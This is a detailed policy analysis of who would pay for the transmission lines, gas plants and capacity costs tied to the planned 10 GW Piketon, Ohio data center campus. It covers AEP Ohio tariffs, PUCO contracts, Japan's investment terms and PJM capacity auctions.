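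The tariff blocks one way of avoiding transmission charges by barring new data centers from AEP Ohio's pilot programs, which base a customer's charge on its use during one or six peak hours of the year. SB Energy therefore could not avoid the retail charge by running its own generators for a few hours, as PJM's normal method might allow.

Under the tariff alone, SB Energy would pay its share of the general transmission charge, but not the full cost of the Piketon lines or of any gas plant. AEP Ohio's standard letter of agreement might not cover those costs either. In its November 2025 letter, the utility said the reimbursement for cancelled projects covers the local equipment that connects a data center, which leaves out regional upgrades. The Piketon lines would serve one site, but federal officials call them a regional improvement and Ohio has asked PJM to plan them. SB Energy's obligation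 under a standard letter of agreement also ends when the equipment is finished.

The "dedicated data center rate structure" in the Department of Energy's fact sheet must therefore go beyond Schedule DCT to do what the department described. It would probably be what Ohio calls a reasonable arrangement. Section 4905.31 of the Ohio Revised Code lets a utility and a customer agree on special terms, but PUCO must approve the agreement before it takes effect and can change it later.

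PUCO has already approved such contracts for data centers. The closest precedent is a three-year arrangement in case 25-1096-EL-AEC, which lets Meta use capacity at the substation built for Intel. According to the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *OMA Energy Weekly Briefing* (December 19, 2025), the data center tariff still applies to Meta, but PUCO waived some of its terms, including the early termination penalties and the ramp-up rules. The short contract was a sensible reason for the waiver because Meta was using existing equipment. SB Energy has a much weaker case for the same treatment because it needs new equipment that will last for decades.

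Two other special contracts let AEP Ohio own fuel cells at data centers run by Amazon Web Services and Cologix. Amazon will pay for its fuel cells over six years and Cologix over 15, according to the public radio station WYSU (2025). The manufacturers appealed those approvals too, arguing that a utility may not lawfully own such equipment. By approving these contracts, PUCO showed that it is willing to let AEP Ohio charge a data center directly for equipment that serves it, and a contract for the Piketon lines could work similarly.

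A special contract could protect other customers better than the tariff does if it made SB Energy pay the lines' whole revenue requirement until AEP has recovered its investment, regardless of how many buildings open. It could protect them less if PUCO relaxed the minimum charge or the collateral to help the project. Ohio law has allowed utilities to charge other customers for the revenue they give up in economic development deals, and AEP Ohio's tariff book includes an Economic Development Cost Recovery Rider. A discount for SB Energy could therefore raise household bills unless PUCO ruled that out.

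No PUCO case for a campus contract appears to have been public by early December 2026. The agreement AEP counts in its contracted load may be a standard one under the tariff, but it seems more likely to be a special contract that depends on later approval, because AEP expected regulatory review after the signing and the standard terms don't provide what the companies promised. Once AEP Ohio files a special contract, the Consumers' Counsel can ask PUCO to reject or change it before it takes effect.

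### Changes in Ohio law

House Bill 15, passed in 2025, encouraged customers to build power plants on their own side of the meter, according to a presentation by the chair of PUCO. That could make it easier for the campus to rely on its own plants and reserve less capacity from AEP Ohio. The law also abolished electric security plans, the multi-year pricing plans that Ohio utilities used to file. PUCO approved AEP Ohio's transmission rider as part of one of these plans. When that plan ends, PUCO may have to authorize the rider another way, and the tariff's minimum charge could then apply to a transmission charge with a different design.

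House Bill 706, introduced in March 2026, would extend similar data center rules to every Ohio utility. *AEP Ohio Data Center Tariff*, an anonymous online cost guide, reports that the bill would require 12-year contracts and ban shifting costs to other customers. The guide gives the wrong case number for AEP Ohio's tariff, so its account of the bill may also be unreliable. The contract length would make little difference at Piketon, where AEP Ohio's tariff already requires up to 12 years. A ban on cost shifting could matter a great deal, because PUCO can waive tariff terms in a special contract but not a statute.

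## Who pays for the gas power plants

The gas plants would cost $33.3 billion, almost eight times as much as the Piketon lines. But AEP Ohio's customers are better protected from this cost than from the cost of the lines, because AEP Ohio won't own the plants and Ohio law gives it no ordinary way to charge customers for them. The money is supposed to come from Japan, and whoever owns the plants will have to earn it back by selling power.

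### Japan's money

In 2025 Japan pledged to put $550 billion into the United States as a condition of lower US tariffs. The *Memorandum of Understanding* that the two governments signed that September sets out the procedure. A committee chaired by the US Commerce Secretary recommends projects, the president selects them, and Japan has at least 45 business days to send the money. The Ohio gas plants were in the first batch of projects, which the US government announced on February 17, 2026.

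Japan may not invest the full amount, because the memorandum is not legally binding and either government can end it by written notice. Japan can also refuse to fund a project, although it would give up some interest and the United States could raise tariffs on Japanese goods. Investments are due by January 19, 2029, about three years before SB Energy expects to finish the campus, so Japan would have to provide the money for the later plants well in advance.

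Japan's negotiator, Ryosei Akazawa, has described the money as loans that earn interest and loan guarantees that earn fees, according to IELP Blog's *Have the Japanese turned investment lemons into investment project lemonade?* (2025). The first payment for a gas project combined equity and loans. The state-owned Japan Bank for International Cooperation (JBIC) put equity into a US company, Japan Invest 3, and on April 17 agreed to lend it about $630 million. Private lenders brought the total to about $1.9 billion, according to JBIC's *Financing for Natural Gas Generation Project in United States* (2026). A Japanese state insurer covers the private lenders' part. Japan Invest 3 then invests the money in the project.

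JBIC did not name the state, but Jiji Press' *JBIC, Commercial Banks to Lend 2.2 B. Dollars for U.S. Investment* (2026) identifies the gas project as the one in Ohio. The loans equal less than 6 percent of the $33.3 billion. JBIC called them the initial investment and does not appear to have announced another loan for Ohio by early December. In August it signed a similar first loan for a gas project in Pennsylvania, with total financing of about $2.4 billion, according to JBIC's *Financing for Natural Gas Generation Project in Pennsylvania, United States* (2026). A small first loan seems normal for these projects, but most of the Ohio money is still only planned.

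The United States will set up a separate company for each investment and manage it. The two governments will split the company's free cash flow equally until each has received a target amount for the period, and after that the United States will take 90 percent. In simplified form the target is

A = i(I − P) + I/n + C

I is the amount Japan invested, P is the principal it has already got back, and i is the interest rate. n is the expected life of the plants in years or 20, whichever is less. C is any shortfall from earlier periods.

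If Japan invested the full $33.3 billion at 5 percent for 20 years, its repayment target for the first year would be $3.33 billion, half of it interest. The United States would receive the same amount, so the plants would have to earn $6.66 billion after fuel and running costs to repay Japan on schedule. That is about 8.3 cents per kilowatt-hour if 9.2 GW ran all year. If the plants earned only $4 billion, Japan would receive $2 billion and carry the remaining $1.33 billion forward.

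Under these terms, if a plant earned too little, Japan's lenders and insurer would take the first losses, and the US government would receive less income. Neither could recover the money from Ohio households. But the US government would also profit from high prices for the plants' power, while promising customers lower prices.

### Who will own the plants

Officials and companies have given different accounts of who will build, own and operate the gas plants. In February the Commerce Department said SB Energy would operate them, as Power Magazine reported. On August 17, SB Energy (2026) said it and SoftBank would build at least 10 GW of generation. About two weeks later it filed to go public and told investors that "we do not expect to own or operate the gas-fired generation facilities". According to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of SB Energy's IPO filing* (2026), the company said a SoftBank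 affiliate outside its control was developing the plants, and that nobody had yet financed, built or contracted them.

The US government is likely to own the plants. Latitude Media names it as the owner, and Switchgear Magazine (2026), citing Cleveland.com, reported in April that Japan would invest while the United States built and owned the plants. This fits the memorandum, which puts the United States in charge of each investment company, although managing an investment company is not quite the same as owning the plants. Bloomberg's *US to Own Nuclear Reactors Paid for by Japan Investment Fund* (2025) reports that the Energy Department has described a similar plan for nuclear reactors. The final ownership documents for the gas plants do not appear to be public.

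Ownership matters because SB Energy made promises about power it may not control. Its co-chief executive, Abhijeet Sathe, told manufacturers in August that "we're going to generate an electron for an electron", according to the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *PORTS Project Shows What Big Investment Should Bring* (2026). To keep that promise, SB Energy would need a contract with the plants' owner that reserves their output for the campus.

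Federal ownership of the power plants could also reduce Pike County's tax revenue. The proposed tax deal with SB Energy leaves the plants taxable, but local governments generally cannot tax federal property without permission from Congress. If the federal government owned the plants outright, the county might collect no tax on the most expensive equipment outside the data centers.

### Why the plants stay out of AEP Ohio's rates

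Ohio has no equivalent of AEP's transmission formula for power plants, because deregulation separated generation from delivery. House Bill 15 tightened this separation in 2025 by abolishing electric security plans. Under those plans, a utility could ask PUCO to let it charge all its customers to support a new power plant that it owned or operated.

Unlike AEP Ohio, utilities in some other states own power plants, and their customers can owe part of the cost. In Louisiana, the utility Entergy is building three gas plants mainly to serve a Meta data center, and state regulators approved them in August 2025. Meta's contract lasts 15 years, but gas plants usually run for 30 or more, so Entergy's other customers could owe part of the remaining cost if Meta left. AEP's utilities in states such as Indiana and West Virginia also own power plants, so their take-or-pay contracts protect households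 from a cost that AEP Ohio's customers don't face.

A change in the law could still make customers help pay for the gas plants. In the 1950s AEP and other utilities built two coal plants to supply the uranium works at Piketon, the same site as the data center. The utilities kept the plants after the federal government stopped buying the power in 2003, and in 2019 Ohio legislators made electricity customers across the state cover the plants' losses. House Bill 15 ended that charge, but a later legislature could create another if the new gas plants lost their main customer.

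A contract could also leave AEP Ohio's other customers paying for the plants, even without a new law. The Department of Energy said the project would pay for its power plants as well as its lines through a special rate. If AEP Ohio bought power from the plants and resold it to SB Energy under that rate, AEP Ohio would owe the plants' owner even if SB Energy stopped paying. It would then have a reason to ask PUCO to let it charge other customers. PUCO could prevent this by requiring that AEP Ohio's obligation to the owner end if SB Energy stops paying.

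PJM's planned emergency purchase of new supply is another possible exception. If the Piketon plants won a long contract through it, customers might have to pay a fixed price even after the market price fell. No one has announced such a contract.

### How the plants would earn their money

The campus will probably be the main buyer of the plants' power. In the memorandum, the United States agreed to look for long-term buyers for projects like this one. How much of the plants' cost the data centers pay will depend on the campus's contract price, which does not appear to be public.

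The money would pass from OpenAI to SB Energy as rent, and then to the plants' owner as payment for power. OpenAI has agreed to lease about 8 GW of computing capacity for 20 years (OpenAI, 2026). Cooling and other equipment account for the rest of the campus's 10 GW. OpenAI will start paying for each part of the campus only when SB Energy completes it, so a plant that opened before its data centers would need other buyers for its power.

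Nvidia has agreed to provide credit support for the land, power and buildings needed for the first 4.25 GW of computing. This would make SB Energy's payments more reliable for roughly half the campus. Nvidia has only an option on the other half. Neither company has said whether "power" includes payments to the owner of the gas plants.

The plants could also sell energy and capacity in PJM's markets. At the 2027/28 capacity price, the full 9.2 GW would earn $1.1 billion a year, but the plants would earn less because PJM gives credit for only part of a plant's rated output. Even $1.1 billion is only about a third of Japan's first-year target in the example above. The plants would need large profits on energy, or a high price from the campus, to make up the rest.

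Customers throughout PJM would pay for any power the plants sold there, as they pay every other generator. They would pay the market price regardless of what the plants cost to build. If construction went $5 billion over budget, the owner could not raise the market price to recover the extra cost.

### What "connect to the local grid" means

After the March announcement, the Department of Energy wrote that the new generation would connect to the local grid "to prevent costs to American families". The connection alone would not prevent those costs. It would let the plants sell spare power to other customers and let the campus use power from other companies' plants when its own were not running.

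On November 19 the Ohio Power Siting Board approved gas plants in Fairfield and Pickaway counties that will each serve a neighboring data center and have no connection to the grid. The Fairfield project will have 1,350 MW of generation and a 1,040 MW battery, according to Pickerington Online's *OPSB Approves Natural Gas Power Plant in Millersport* (2026). An isolated plant can't sell surplus power or help the grid in an emergency, but a data center that relied on it entirely would not add to PJM's demand. The owner must buy enough spare equipment to keep the computers running through breakdowns.

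At Piketon, PJM's other power plants would provide much of that backup. Losing one average-sized turbine would leave the campus about 130 MW short, which the grid could easily supply. An interruption in the gas supply would be far more serious. If it stopped half the plants, the campus would have to shut down half its load or take about 5 GW from the grid.

Officials said in March that the project would have both on-site and grid-connected generation, CBS News reported. The Energy Mag's *SoftBank, DOE Back 10GW Ohio AI Data Center and Power Buildout* (2026) adds that the gas generation will be spread over several locations. Some turbines might therefore serve nearby buildings directly while others sold all their output through PJM. The mix would affect how much of the campus's demand AEP Ohio metered, and so how much SB Energy paid toward the existing grid.

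### The first 800 megawatts and the last gigawatt

OpenAI expects the campus to get its first 800 MW in 2028, a year earlier than AEP Ohio estimated in March, "largely using existing AEP infrastructure". OpenAI wrote that later phases would need new power plants and lines, which implies the first phase could open without them. Unless a gas plant were running by 2028, the campus would start by buying 800 MW from the existing supply, and Sathe's "electron for an electron" would come later.

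This 800 MW of early demand is different from the 0.8 GW of generation that was not part of the gas plan in March. No company has said what that generation would be. The company Oklo plans up to 1,200 MW of small nuclear reactors at Piketon, but PUCO's chair has listed them as a separate project. PJM's study now covers 10.2 GW of gas, which would be enough without any other source.

Japan's $33.3 billion is for 9.2 GW, or about $3,620 per kilowatt. At the same price, the additional gigawatt of gas power would cost $3.6 billion, and no one has announced who will provide that money. Ohio customers would not owe it, but without the additional gigawatt, the campus would need more power from PJM at full load.

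### Turbines, permits and the pipeline

By September 30, SoftBank had paid ¥1.5 trillion, about $9.5 billion, toward power equipment for its US data center projects, including Piketon. In November it reported a loss of $3.7 billion on those orders, most of it advance payments it could not get back, according to EconoTimes' *SoftBank Books $3.73 Billion Loss on U.S. Power Generation Equipment* (2026). The subsidiary that placed the orders may get rebates of up to $2.1 billion over 10 years if it buys more equipment.

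SoftBank cancelled reservations for 13 GW of gas turbines, according to Tom's Hardware's *Softbank loses $3.7 billion on canceled AI data center gas turbine orders*. That is more than the Piketon project needs, so the cancellations do not necessarily mean fewer plants there. Marcellus Drilling News reported that PJM's October filing still listed 77 turbines for the site. SoftBank's shareholders bear the $3.7 billion loss. It is unclear whether the Japanese funding will repay SoftBank for turbines it has already bought.

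The permits are at an early stage:

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| Late May | A company applies for a state permit to build on private land in Pike County |
| May 27 | SB Energy applies to the US Army Corps of Engineers for a permit covering the private land |
| May 29 | JBIC publishes an interim environmental report on the gas plants |
| By October 27 | Ohio's Environmental Protection Agency has applications for data centers and a gas plant |
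| November 19 | Ohio regulators are considering the first plant, of 1.7 GW |

*A company's plan for a massive data center complex in Pike County* (Forster, 2026) and SB Energy's *FAST-41 Initiation Notice Portsmouth Data Center* are the sources for the two applications in May. The notice gives the area of the private land as about 2,700 acres. JBIC approved its loan before the usual environmental documents existed. In a questionnaire published with JBIC's *Interim Environmental Examination Report* (2026), the project's developers wrote that they had not decided where to put the turbines and had no permit package ready.

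By the fall they had chosen a first phase. In the state filings, Salley (2026), in *Beyond the PORTS Fence*, found a plan for six data center buildings. If those six are typical of the 17 buildings in the county's tax proposal, they would use about 3.5 GW, twice the output of the first plant. Opponents are also organizing. *Athens council to address Piketon data center* (Di Giovanni, 2026) reports that the city council in Athens, Ohio, discussed a petition in November to intervene over the PORTS Energy Center.

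The Ohio Power Siting Board must approve each large power plant, but not the data centers. Its standard review takes 150 days, and House Bill 15 created faster reviews, including a 90-day one for plants on existing industrial sites, according to PUCO. A decision on the first plant could therefore come in the first half of 2027. Approval of that plant would still leave more than four-fifths of the planned capacity to be approved.

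The plants' expected emissions give a clue to their running costs. The first phase could emit more than 9 million tons of greenhouse gases a year, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *Huge gas power plant and data center planned in southern Ohio* (2026). If nearly all of that came from the 1.7 GW plant running constantly, the plant would emit about 0.6 tons per megawatt-hour. An efficient modern gas plant, which uses its exhaust heat to make more electricity, emits about 0.4. The developers may therefore be planning simpler turbines, which are quicker to build but burn roughly 50% more fuel for the same power. The extra fuel would make the campus's electricity more expensive over the life of the plants.

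The plants would require a new interstate gas pipeline, according to the Department of Energy. At full output, 10.2 GW of plants would burn roughly 1.5 billion to 2.4 billion cubic feet of gas a day, depending on their efficiency. The pipeline company Kinder Morgan has expressed interest in the project, according to SoftBank Group's *Launch of the "Portsmouth Consortium"*, but the department did not say who would build the pipeline, what it would cost or who would pay for it.

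Interstate pipeline companies normally recover the cost of a pipeline from the customers that reserve space on it, and FERC generally does not let them make existing customers subsidize an expansion. The plants' owner would probably reserve most of the space and include the charge in the price of its power. An Ohio household that heats with gas would pay for the pipeline only if its gas utility reserved space too. The plants' demand could still affect the price of the gas itself.

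### Cutting use in an emergency

No public agreement appears to add a trigger, an amount or a penalty to the emergency commitment in the Department of Energy's fact sheet. OpenAI, whose computers would have to slow down or stop in an emergency, did not include the commitment in the principles it published in August. It did promise to report the project's energy use every year, which could help outsiders check afterwards what happened.

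PJM would be the natural party to order a cut, because it already declares emergencies when it expects a power shortage. A workable contract would require SB Energy to reduce its draw by a fixed number of megawatts within a set time after PJM's order. It would also need a baseline meter reading to measure the reduction against, and a penalty larger than the value of the computing OpenAI would lose. With a smaller penalty, it might be cheaper to keep the computers running and pay.

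If the campus cut its power use, other customers would benefit only if the gas plants kept running. Suppose the plants were producing 10 GW and the campus was using all of it. If the campus cut its use to 7 GW and the plants kept producing 10 GW, 3 GW would flow to other customers. If the plants also cut their output by 3 GW, the rest of the grid would gain nothing. The contract would therefore have to cover the plants as well as the campus, but SB Energy does not expect to own or operate the plants.

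Severe cold is the hardest case. Gas plants accounted for most of the generation PJM lost during a winter storm in December 2022, when equipment froze and fuel ran short. If half the Piketon plants failed in such a storm, the campus would have to cut its use by about 5 GW just to avoid worsening the shortage. If it had promised to cut only a fixed 500 MW, PJM would have to supply the other 4.5 GW.

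## How the campus could change market prices for electricity

An Ohio household's electricity bill could go up even if SB Energy paid for all of the Piketon lines and the owner of the gas plants paid the plants' whole cost, because the household's supplier buys in PJM's markets, where even a small change in price adds up to a large sum. PJM bought 138,318 MW of capacity in its July 2026 auction, according to a PJM news release (2026). If the price had been $12 per megawatt per day higher, an increase of less than 4 percent, the total cost of that capacity would have risen by about $600 million a year, slightly more than the first-year charge for the lines in the earlier example.

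### From a demand forecast to a household bill

PJM plans to hold its next capacity auction in December 2026, for the year that starts in June 2029. The auction begins with a forecast of the region's peak demand, which PJM's *2029/2030 RPM Base Residual Auction Planning Period Parameters* (2026) puts at 171,916 MW, 3.6 percent higher than for the year before.

PJM then works out how much capacity would limit shortages to about one event in ten years. For 2029/30 it needs plants whose rated output is 20.4 percent above the peak, according to Rocha-Garrido (2026), in *Installed Reserve Margin (IRM), Forecast Pool Requirement (FPR)*. But plants break down and solar panels produce nothing at night, so PJM gives each type of plant credit for only part of its rated output. The average credit is 76.68 percent. Multiplying the two figures gives the accredited capacity that PJM needs for each megawatt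 of peak demand:

1.204 × 0.7668 = 0.9232

For the whole region that comes to 158,712 MW. Plant owners offer their accredited capacity at a price, and PJM compares the offers with a demand curve on which the price falls as the amount of capacity rises. The point where the offers meet the curve sets one price for everyone. For 2029/30, that price must be between $181.91 and $337.83 per megawatt per day.

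Suppliers pay for capacity based on how much electricity their customers use at the peak. A household that uses 3 kilowatts at the peak needs about 2.8 kilowatts of accredited capacity, which would cost about $28 a month at the price cap. In 2024/25, when the price was $28.92 per megawatt-day, the same capacity would have cost less than $3 a month.

The July 2026 auction, for 2028/29, ended at that year's price cap of $325. Capacity cost a total of $16.4 billion, although some buyers have their own plants or long-term contracts and do not pay the auction price. PJM still fell 6,831 MW short of its requirement. It will have a reserve of 14.7 percent instead of the 20 percent it wanted, so the risk of a shortage will be higher. Only 525 MW of the capacity it bought came from new plants and upgrades.

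The cap greatly lowers the price. In a simulation without it in PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026), the price for most of the region was $554.72. Buyers would have paid $13.3 billion more and received only 77 MW of extra capacity, because almost every available plant had already sold its output. The household in the example would have paid about $20 more a month. PJM cautions that owners might have made different offers without a cap. Over several years, a higher price could lead companies to build more plants.

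Data centers account for much of the cost. PJM's independent market monitor estimated that existing and planned data centers added $6.5 billion, or 65.5 percent, to the cost of the 2027/28 auction. For 2028/29, Industrial Info estimates $6.3 billion, or 38 percent of the total. Data centers pay part of this themselves because they need capacity too, so they would account for at most about $11 of the household's $28 a month.

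Capacity is only one part of a bill, so a large percentage change in its price produces a smaller percentage change in the total. When the capacity price rose 22 percent for 2026/27, PJM (2025) expected some customers' bills to rise by 1.5 to 5 percent.

### Whether the campus would supply its own capacity

A campus drawing 10 GW at the regional peak would need 9.23 GW of accredited capacity. The gas plants have a rated output of about that much, but PJM would credit them with only part of it, depending on the type of plant. PJM's *ELCC Class Ratings for the 2029/2030 Base Residual Auction* gives three ratings that could apply. One is for combined-cycle plants, which are more efficient because they reuse exhaust heat. The other two are for simple turbines, which PJM rates much higher if they can switch to oil when gas runs short.

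| Type of gas plant | Rating | Credit for 9.2 GW | Shortfall | Credit for 10.2 GW | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined cycle | 75% | 6.90 GW | 2.33 GW | 7.65 GW | 1.58 GW |
| Simple turbine, gas only | 59% | 5.43 GW | 3.80 GW | 6.02 GW | 3.21 GW |
| Simple turbine with oil backup | 76% | 6.99 GW | 2.24 GW | 7.75 GW | 1.48 GW |

In every case, the campus supplies less capacity than it needs by PJM's count. Covering its own needs would take about 12.3 GW of combined-cycle plants or 15.6 GW of gas-only turbines. The campus could meet Sathe's promise of "an electron for an electron" on an ordinary day and still leave PJM short of capacity, because PJM plans for the worst days, when some of the plants will not be running.

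The high emissions expected from the first plant suggest simple-cycle turbines, so the largest shortfall is a real possibility. Storing oil as a backup fuel would be a good remedy. It would raise the accredited capacity of 10.2 GW of turbines by 1.7 GW, worth about $214 million a year at the 2029/30 price cap. But the developers would need permits to burn oil and enough of it on site to last through a long cold spell.

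These results depend on how much power the campus draws at the peak. If it drew the 10.4 GW in AEP's contracted load, each shortfall would be about 0.4 GW larger. If the computers used only 8.5 GW, the campus would need 7.85 GW of accredited capacity, and 10.2 GW of combined-cycle plants would come within 0.2 GW of supplying it.

The ratings will also change before the campus is complete. PJM lowered the rating for gas-only turbines from 67 percent for 2028/29 to 59 percent for 2029/30 because more of the risk of shortages now falls in winter, when those turbines perform worst. PJM's *Preliminary ELCC Class Ratings For Period Delivery Year 2028/29* rates them at 60 percent in 2032/33 and 71 percent ten years later, while combined-cycle plants stay close to 75 percent. PJM treats these later figures as indicative only. Even at 71 percent, 10.2 GW of turbines would count for 7.2 GW, about 2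 GW less than the campus would need under the 2029/30 requirement.

A shortfall of this size matters because PJM has no surplus to cover it. In Rocha-Garrido's planning case for 2029/30, the region's plants fall 2,693 MW short of the requirement. The campus and its 10.2 GW of plants would widen that gap by 1.5 to 3.2 GW, which could more than double it. The planning case leaves out some of the market's rules, so it is not a forecast of the auction.

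SB Energy or its supplier would have to pay for the missing capacity, which would cost roughly $180 million to $400 million a year at the cap. That payment would not itself add supply, so if no new plants were built, the campus would compete with other customers for the same capacity and could drive up the price for everyone.

SB Energy could close the gap by selling PJM a commitment to cut the campus's power use on demand. PJM credits 90 percent of the promised cut, so the campus would need to commit 1.6 to 3.6 GW. That is more than the 1.22 GW that all customers in the AEP zone together sold in July. The emergency commitment in the Department of Energy's fact sheet could serve this purpose if it were for a cut of that size.

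### If the data centers or the plants come first

The 10 GW campus and the plants will be built gradually, so the table applies the 2029/30 figures to several stages of construction. Each range runs from the value for gas-only turbines to the value for turbines with oil backup.

| Campus demand | Gas plants running | Capacity needed | Capacity credited | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 GW | None | 0.7 GW | None | 0.7 GW short |
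| 3 GW | 1.7 GW | 2.8 GW | 1.0–1.3 GW | 1.5–1.8 GW short |
| 10 GW | None | 9.2 GW | None | 9.2 GW short |
| 5 GW | 10.2 GW | 4.6 GW | 6.0–7.8 GW | 1.4–3.1 GW surplus |
| None | 10.2 GW | None | 6.0–7.8 GW | 6.0–7.8 GW surplus |

PJM has already held its main capacity auction for 2028/29 and bought less capacity than it needed. If its demand forecast left out the 800 MW that OpenAI expects the campus to get in 2028, adding that load would increase the shortage by about 11 percent.

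The first 1.7 GW plant would support only part of the first phase. Its accredited capacity would cover 1.1 to 1.4 GW of data centers, or about two of the six buildings in the state filings. A contract could let SB Energy open new buildings only when it had enough accredited capacity for them. With all 10.2 GW of plants running, the campus could reach 6.5 to 8.4 GW before it needed capacity from anyone else.

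Other customers would gain most if the plants started running before the data center. A surplus of 6.0 to 7.8 GW would remove most or all of a shortage like the one in July, and the price might then fall below the cap. This scenario best supports the claim that the project will make electricity cheaper. But the plants' owner seems to have little reason to choose it. The owner would be paying for 10 GW of plants without its main customer, and the more it sold into PJM's market, the lower the price it would receive.

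Because of the auction schedule, the campus is more likely to affect prices by being counted before the power plants than after them. PJM adds a data center to demand when it accepts a utility's forecast, but adds a planned power plant to its planning case only after the owner gives notice that it intends to offer the plant's capacity. The owner has reason to wait until it is sure of the opening date, because it can owe penalties if it sells capacity and the plant isn't ready. The campus could therefore count as demand a year or more before the plants count as supply, even if SB Energy opened both on the same day.

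### How a forecast can raise prices

PJM normally holds its main auction about three years before the power is needed, so it relies on a forecast of demand. It starts with ordinary growth in demand and adds the large projects that utilities report. Each gigawatt it adds raises the capacity requirement by about 0.92 GW, so customers can pay more because of a data center that never opens.

Canary Media's *Questionable data center forecasts are driving up Ohio power bills*, from September 2026, reports criticism of very high demand forecasts for Ohio that rely on ambitious data center plans. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association alleged that AEP Ohio's forecast was too high by at least 3.3 GW. An error of 3.3 GW would add about 3 GW to PJM's requirement. Removing 3 GW from the July auction would still have left PJM almost 4 GW short, so the price would probably have stayed at the cap. AEP Ohio's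 forecast alone can't explain the price, though similar errors by several utilities could.

Newer forecasts give the critics some support. Howland (2026), in *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*, reports that utilities across PJM have lowered their forecasts of demand from large customers. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies calculated that the 2028/29 shortage could now be as small as 630 MW. If the forecasts account for the whole change, the utilities removed about 6.6 GW of expected demand within a few months of the auction. With the lower forecasts, the July price might have been below $325. Closer to the delivery year, PJM holds smaller auctions where it can sell back capacity it no longer needs. But it has little to sell back when it did not buy enough, and those auctions do not change the July price.

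AEP responds to these doubts by citing its signed contracts, and PJM says demand from large customers is growing faster than new supply. The criticism could still be right even if both points are true, because a customer can contract for far more power than it uses.

PJM's 2026 forecast, which both the July and December auctions use, is very unlikely to include the full campus. PJM normally publishes its forecast in January, and the partners announced the deal in March. PJM could also have reached its forecast of 13.7 GW of large new loads in AEP's part of Ohio by 2035 without the campus, since AEP had 12 GW of contracted load in the state before it counted SB Energy. However, PJM has not listed the individual projects behind its regional figure, and AEP could have included an early phase at Piketon without naming it.

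The 2027 forecast will probably be the first to include a large part of the campus, because AEP now treats all 10.4 GW as contracted. PJM plans to buy capacity for the year starting in June 2030 at its next auction, in May 2027. Unless FERC approves another cap, that auction will also be the first without the current price limits. The campus could therefore affect the price in that auction more than a year before it draws any power.

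If the forecast for 2030/31 included 3 GW of demand at Piketon and only the first gas plant offered its capacity, the campus would add about 1.5 to 1.8 GW to any shortage. The effect on the price depends on the demand curve and on how many other plants take part, and neither is known yet. Each increase of $50 per megawatt per day would cost the household in the example about $4.20 a month. If PJM bought as much capacity as it did in July, each such increase would cost buyers in the auction $2.5 billion a year, more than four times the yearly charge for the Piketon lines.

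The increase could be larger in Ohio than in the eastern part of PJM. For the December auction, PJM has added a separate demand curve for its western area, which includes Ohio, because the lines into the area have less room to spare, mainly due to large forecast increases in local demand. If the area could not import enough capacity, its price could rise above the price elsewhere. In PJM's simulation of the July auction without a cap, the Chicago area's price was $776.69, 40 percent higher than in the rest of the region. The Piketon plants would help prevent a higher local price if they opened on time, since they would be in the same area as the campus.

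### PJM's emergency purchase of new supply

Since the auctions have not produced enough new plants, PJM wants to make a one-time purchase for 2028/29, which it calls the Reliability Backstop Procurement. The contracts would last up to 15 years, while a normal auction covers one. Developers can borrow money more easily when their price is guaranteed for that long, but the buyers must keep paying even if the data centers don't arrive.

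*PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall* (Howland, 2026) reports that PJM, when it proposed the purchase, acknowledged that the plan depends on states to keep the cost away from ordinary customers. PJM bills the companies that buy power for retail customers, and it has no authority over how those companies divide the bill. In August PUCO told FERC that data centers should be wholly responsible for the cost, according to a PUCO press release (2026). PUCO can enforce that in AEP Ohio's rates, but it has less control over a competitive supplier that serves both data centers and households, because it does not set that supplier's prices.

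FERC ruled on September 29, the day before PJM was due to start taking offers. *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal* (PJM Inside Lines, 2026) presents the decision as a broad approval, but *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’* (Howland, 2026) calls it partial and reports that FERC was concerned about who would pay. PJM postponed the purchase, which suggests that FERC's objections were serious.

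The Department of Energy then joined the case, and its *Energy Department Supports FERC’s Call for PJM to Protect Ratepayers* (2026) urged PJM to make large new customers pay for the generation they need. Howland (2026), in *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*, reports that the department also wanted PJM to track whether each project opens, shrinks, falls behind schedule or is cancelled. PJM could use that information to charge the customers responsible for a new plant. Such a system would make the department's promise at Portsmouth easier to check.

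On October 29, PJM filed a new version with different rules on how to divide the cost, how much credit the buying companies need, and what they owe if they leave. PJM now hopes to start on March 1, 2027, and intends to charge the large customers that caused the shortage. If FERC takes its usual 60 days, it will rule in late December.

The cost to households depends on the size of the purchase and on whether PJM's plan for charging data centers works. Suppose PJM had to buy 6,800 MW at $600 per megawatt per day, $275 above the July auction price, and spread the difference across all buyers in its capacity auction. The extra cost would be about $680 million a year, or $1.15 a month for the household in the example. A 630 MW purchase would add about 11 cents a month. Neither amount is a large part of a household's bill, but the household could be paying it until the 2040s.

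### Which customers lose power first

PJM also proposed to protect other customers by cutting off some data centers first. Under its Interim Resource Adequacy Service, large customers connecting after June 1, 2027 would have had to bring new generating capacity or let PJM interrupt their supply when the grid was short of power.

The plan would have covered the campus if FERC had approved it and PJM had applied it to customers like SB Energy. By the calculation above, 10.2 GW of gas plants would leave roughly 1.6 to 3.5 GW of a 10 GW campus without matching capacity. PJM could have cut power to that part first, which would have made blackouts less likely for other customers. PJM also might not have needed to buy capacity for that part, which would have eased some of the upward pressure on prices.

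PUCO supported treating data centers this way but objected to including factories. In its September comments, it asked FERC for a rule limited to data centers and cryptocurrency miners. Its chair, Jenifer French, argued that extra restrictions on manufacturers would be counterproductive while Ohio is trying to attract them.

On October 9, FERC rejected most of the plan because it thought the plan intruded on the states' authority and appeared to be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). FERC kept two small parts, according to *Strike Two* (Marcellus Drilling News, 2026). The objection about authority strengthens PUCO's claim to set such conditions itself, which it could do in a special contract for the campus. The objection about discrimination is harder to apply to Ohio, since PUCO has already given data centers a separate tariff and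 FERC was reviewing a different set of rules.

FERC still expects PJM to deal with the problem. *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision* (Howland, 2026) quotes FERC commissioner David LaCerte, who warned in June that FERC would impose its own solutions if the grid operators failed to act. Howland reported that PJM responded on November 16 with its proposal for joint one-year studies. Other grid operators proposed rules on flexible demand and on customers who bring their own capacity.

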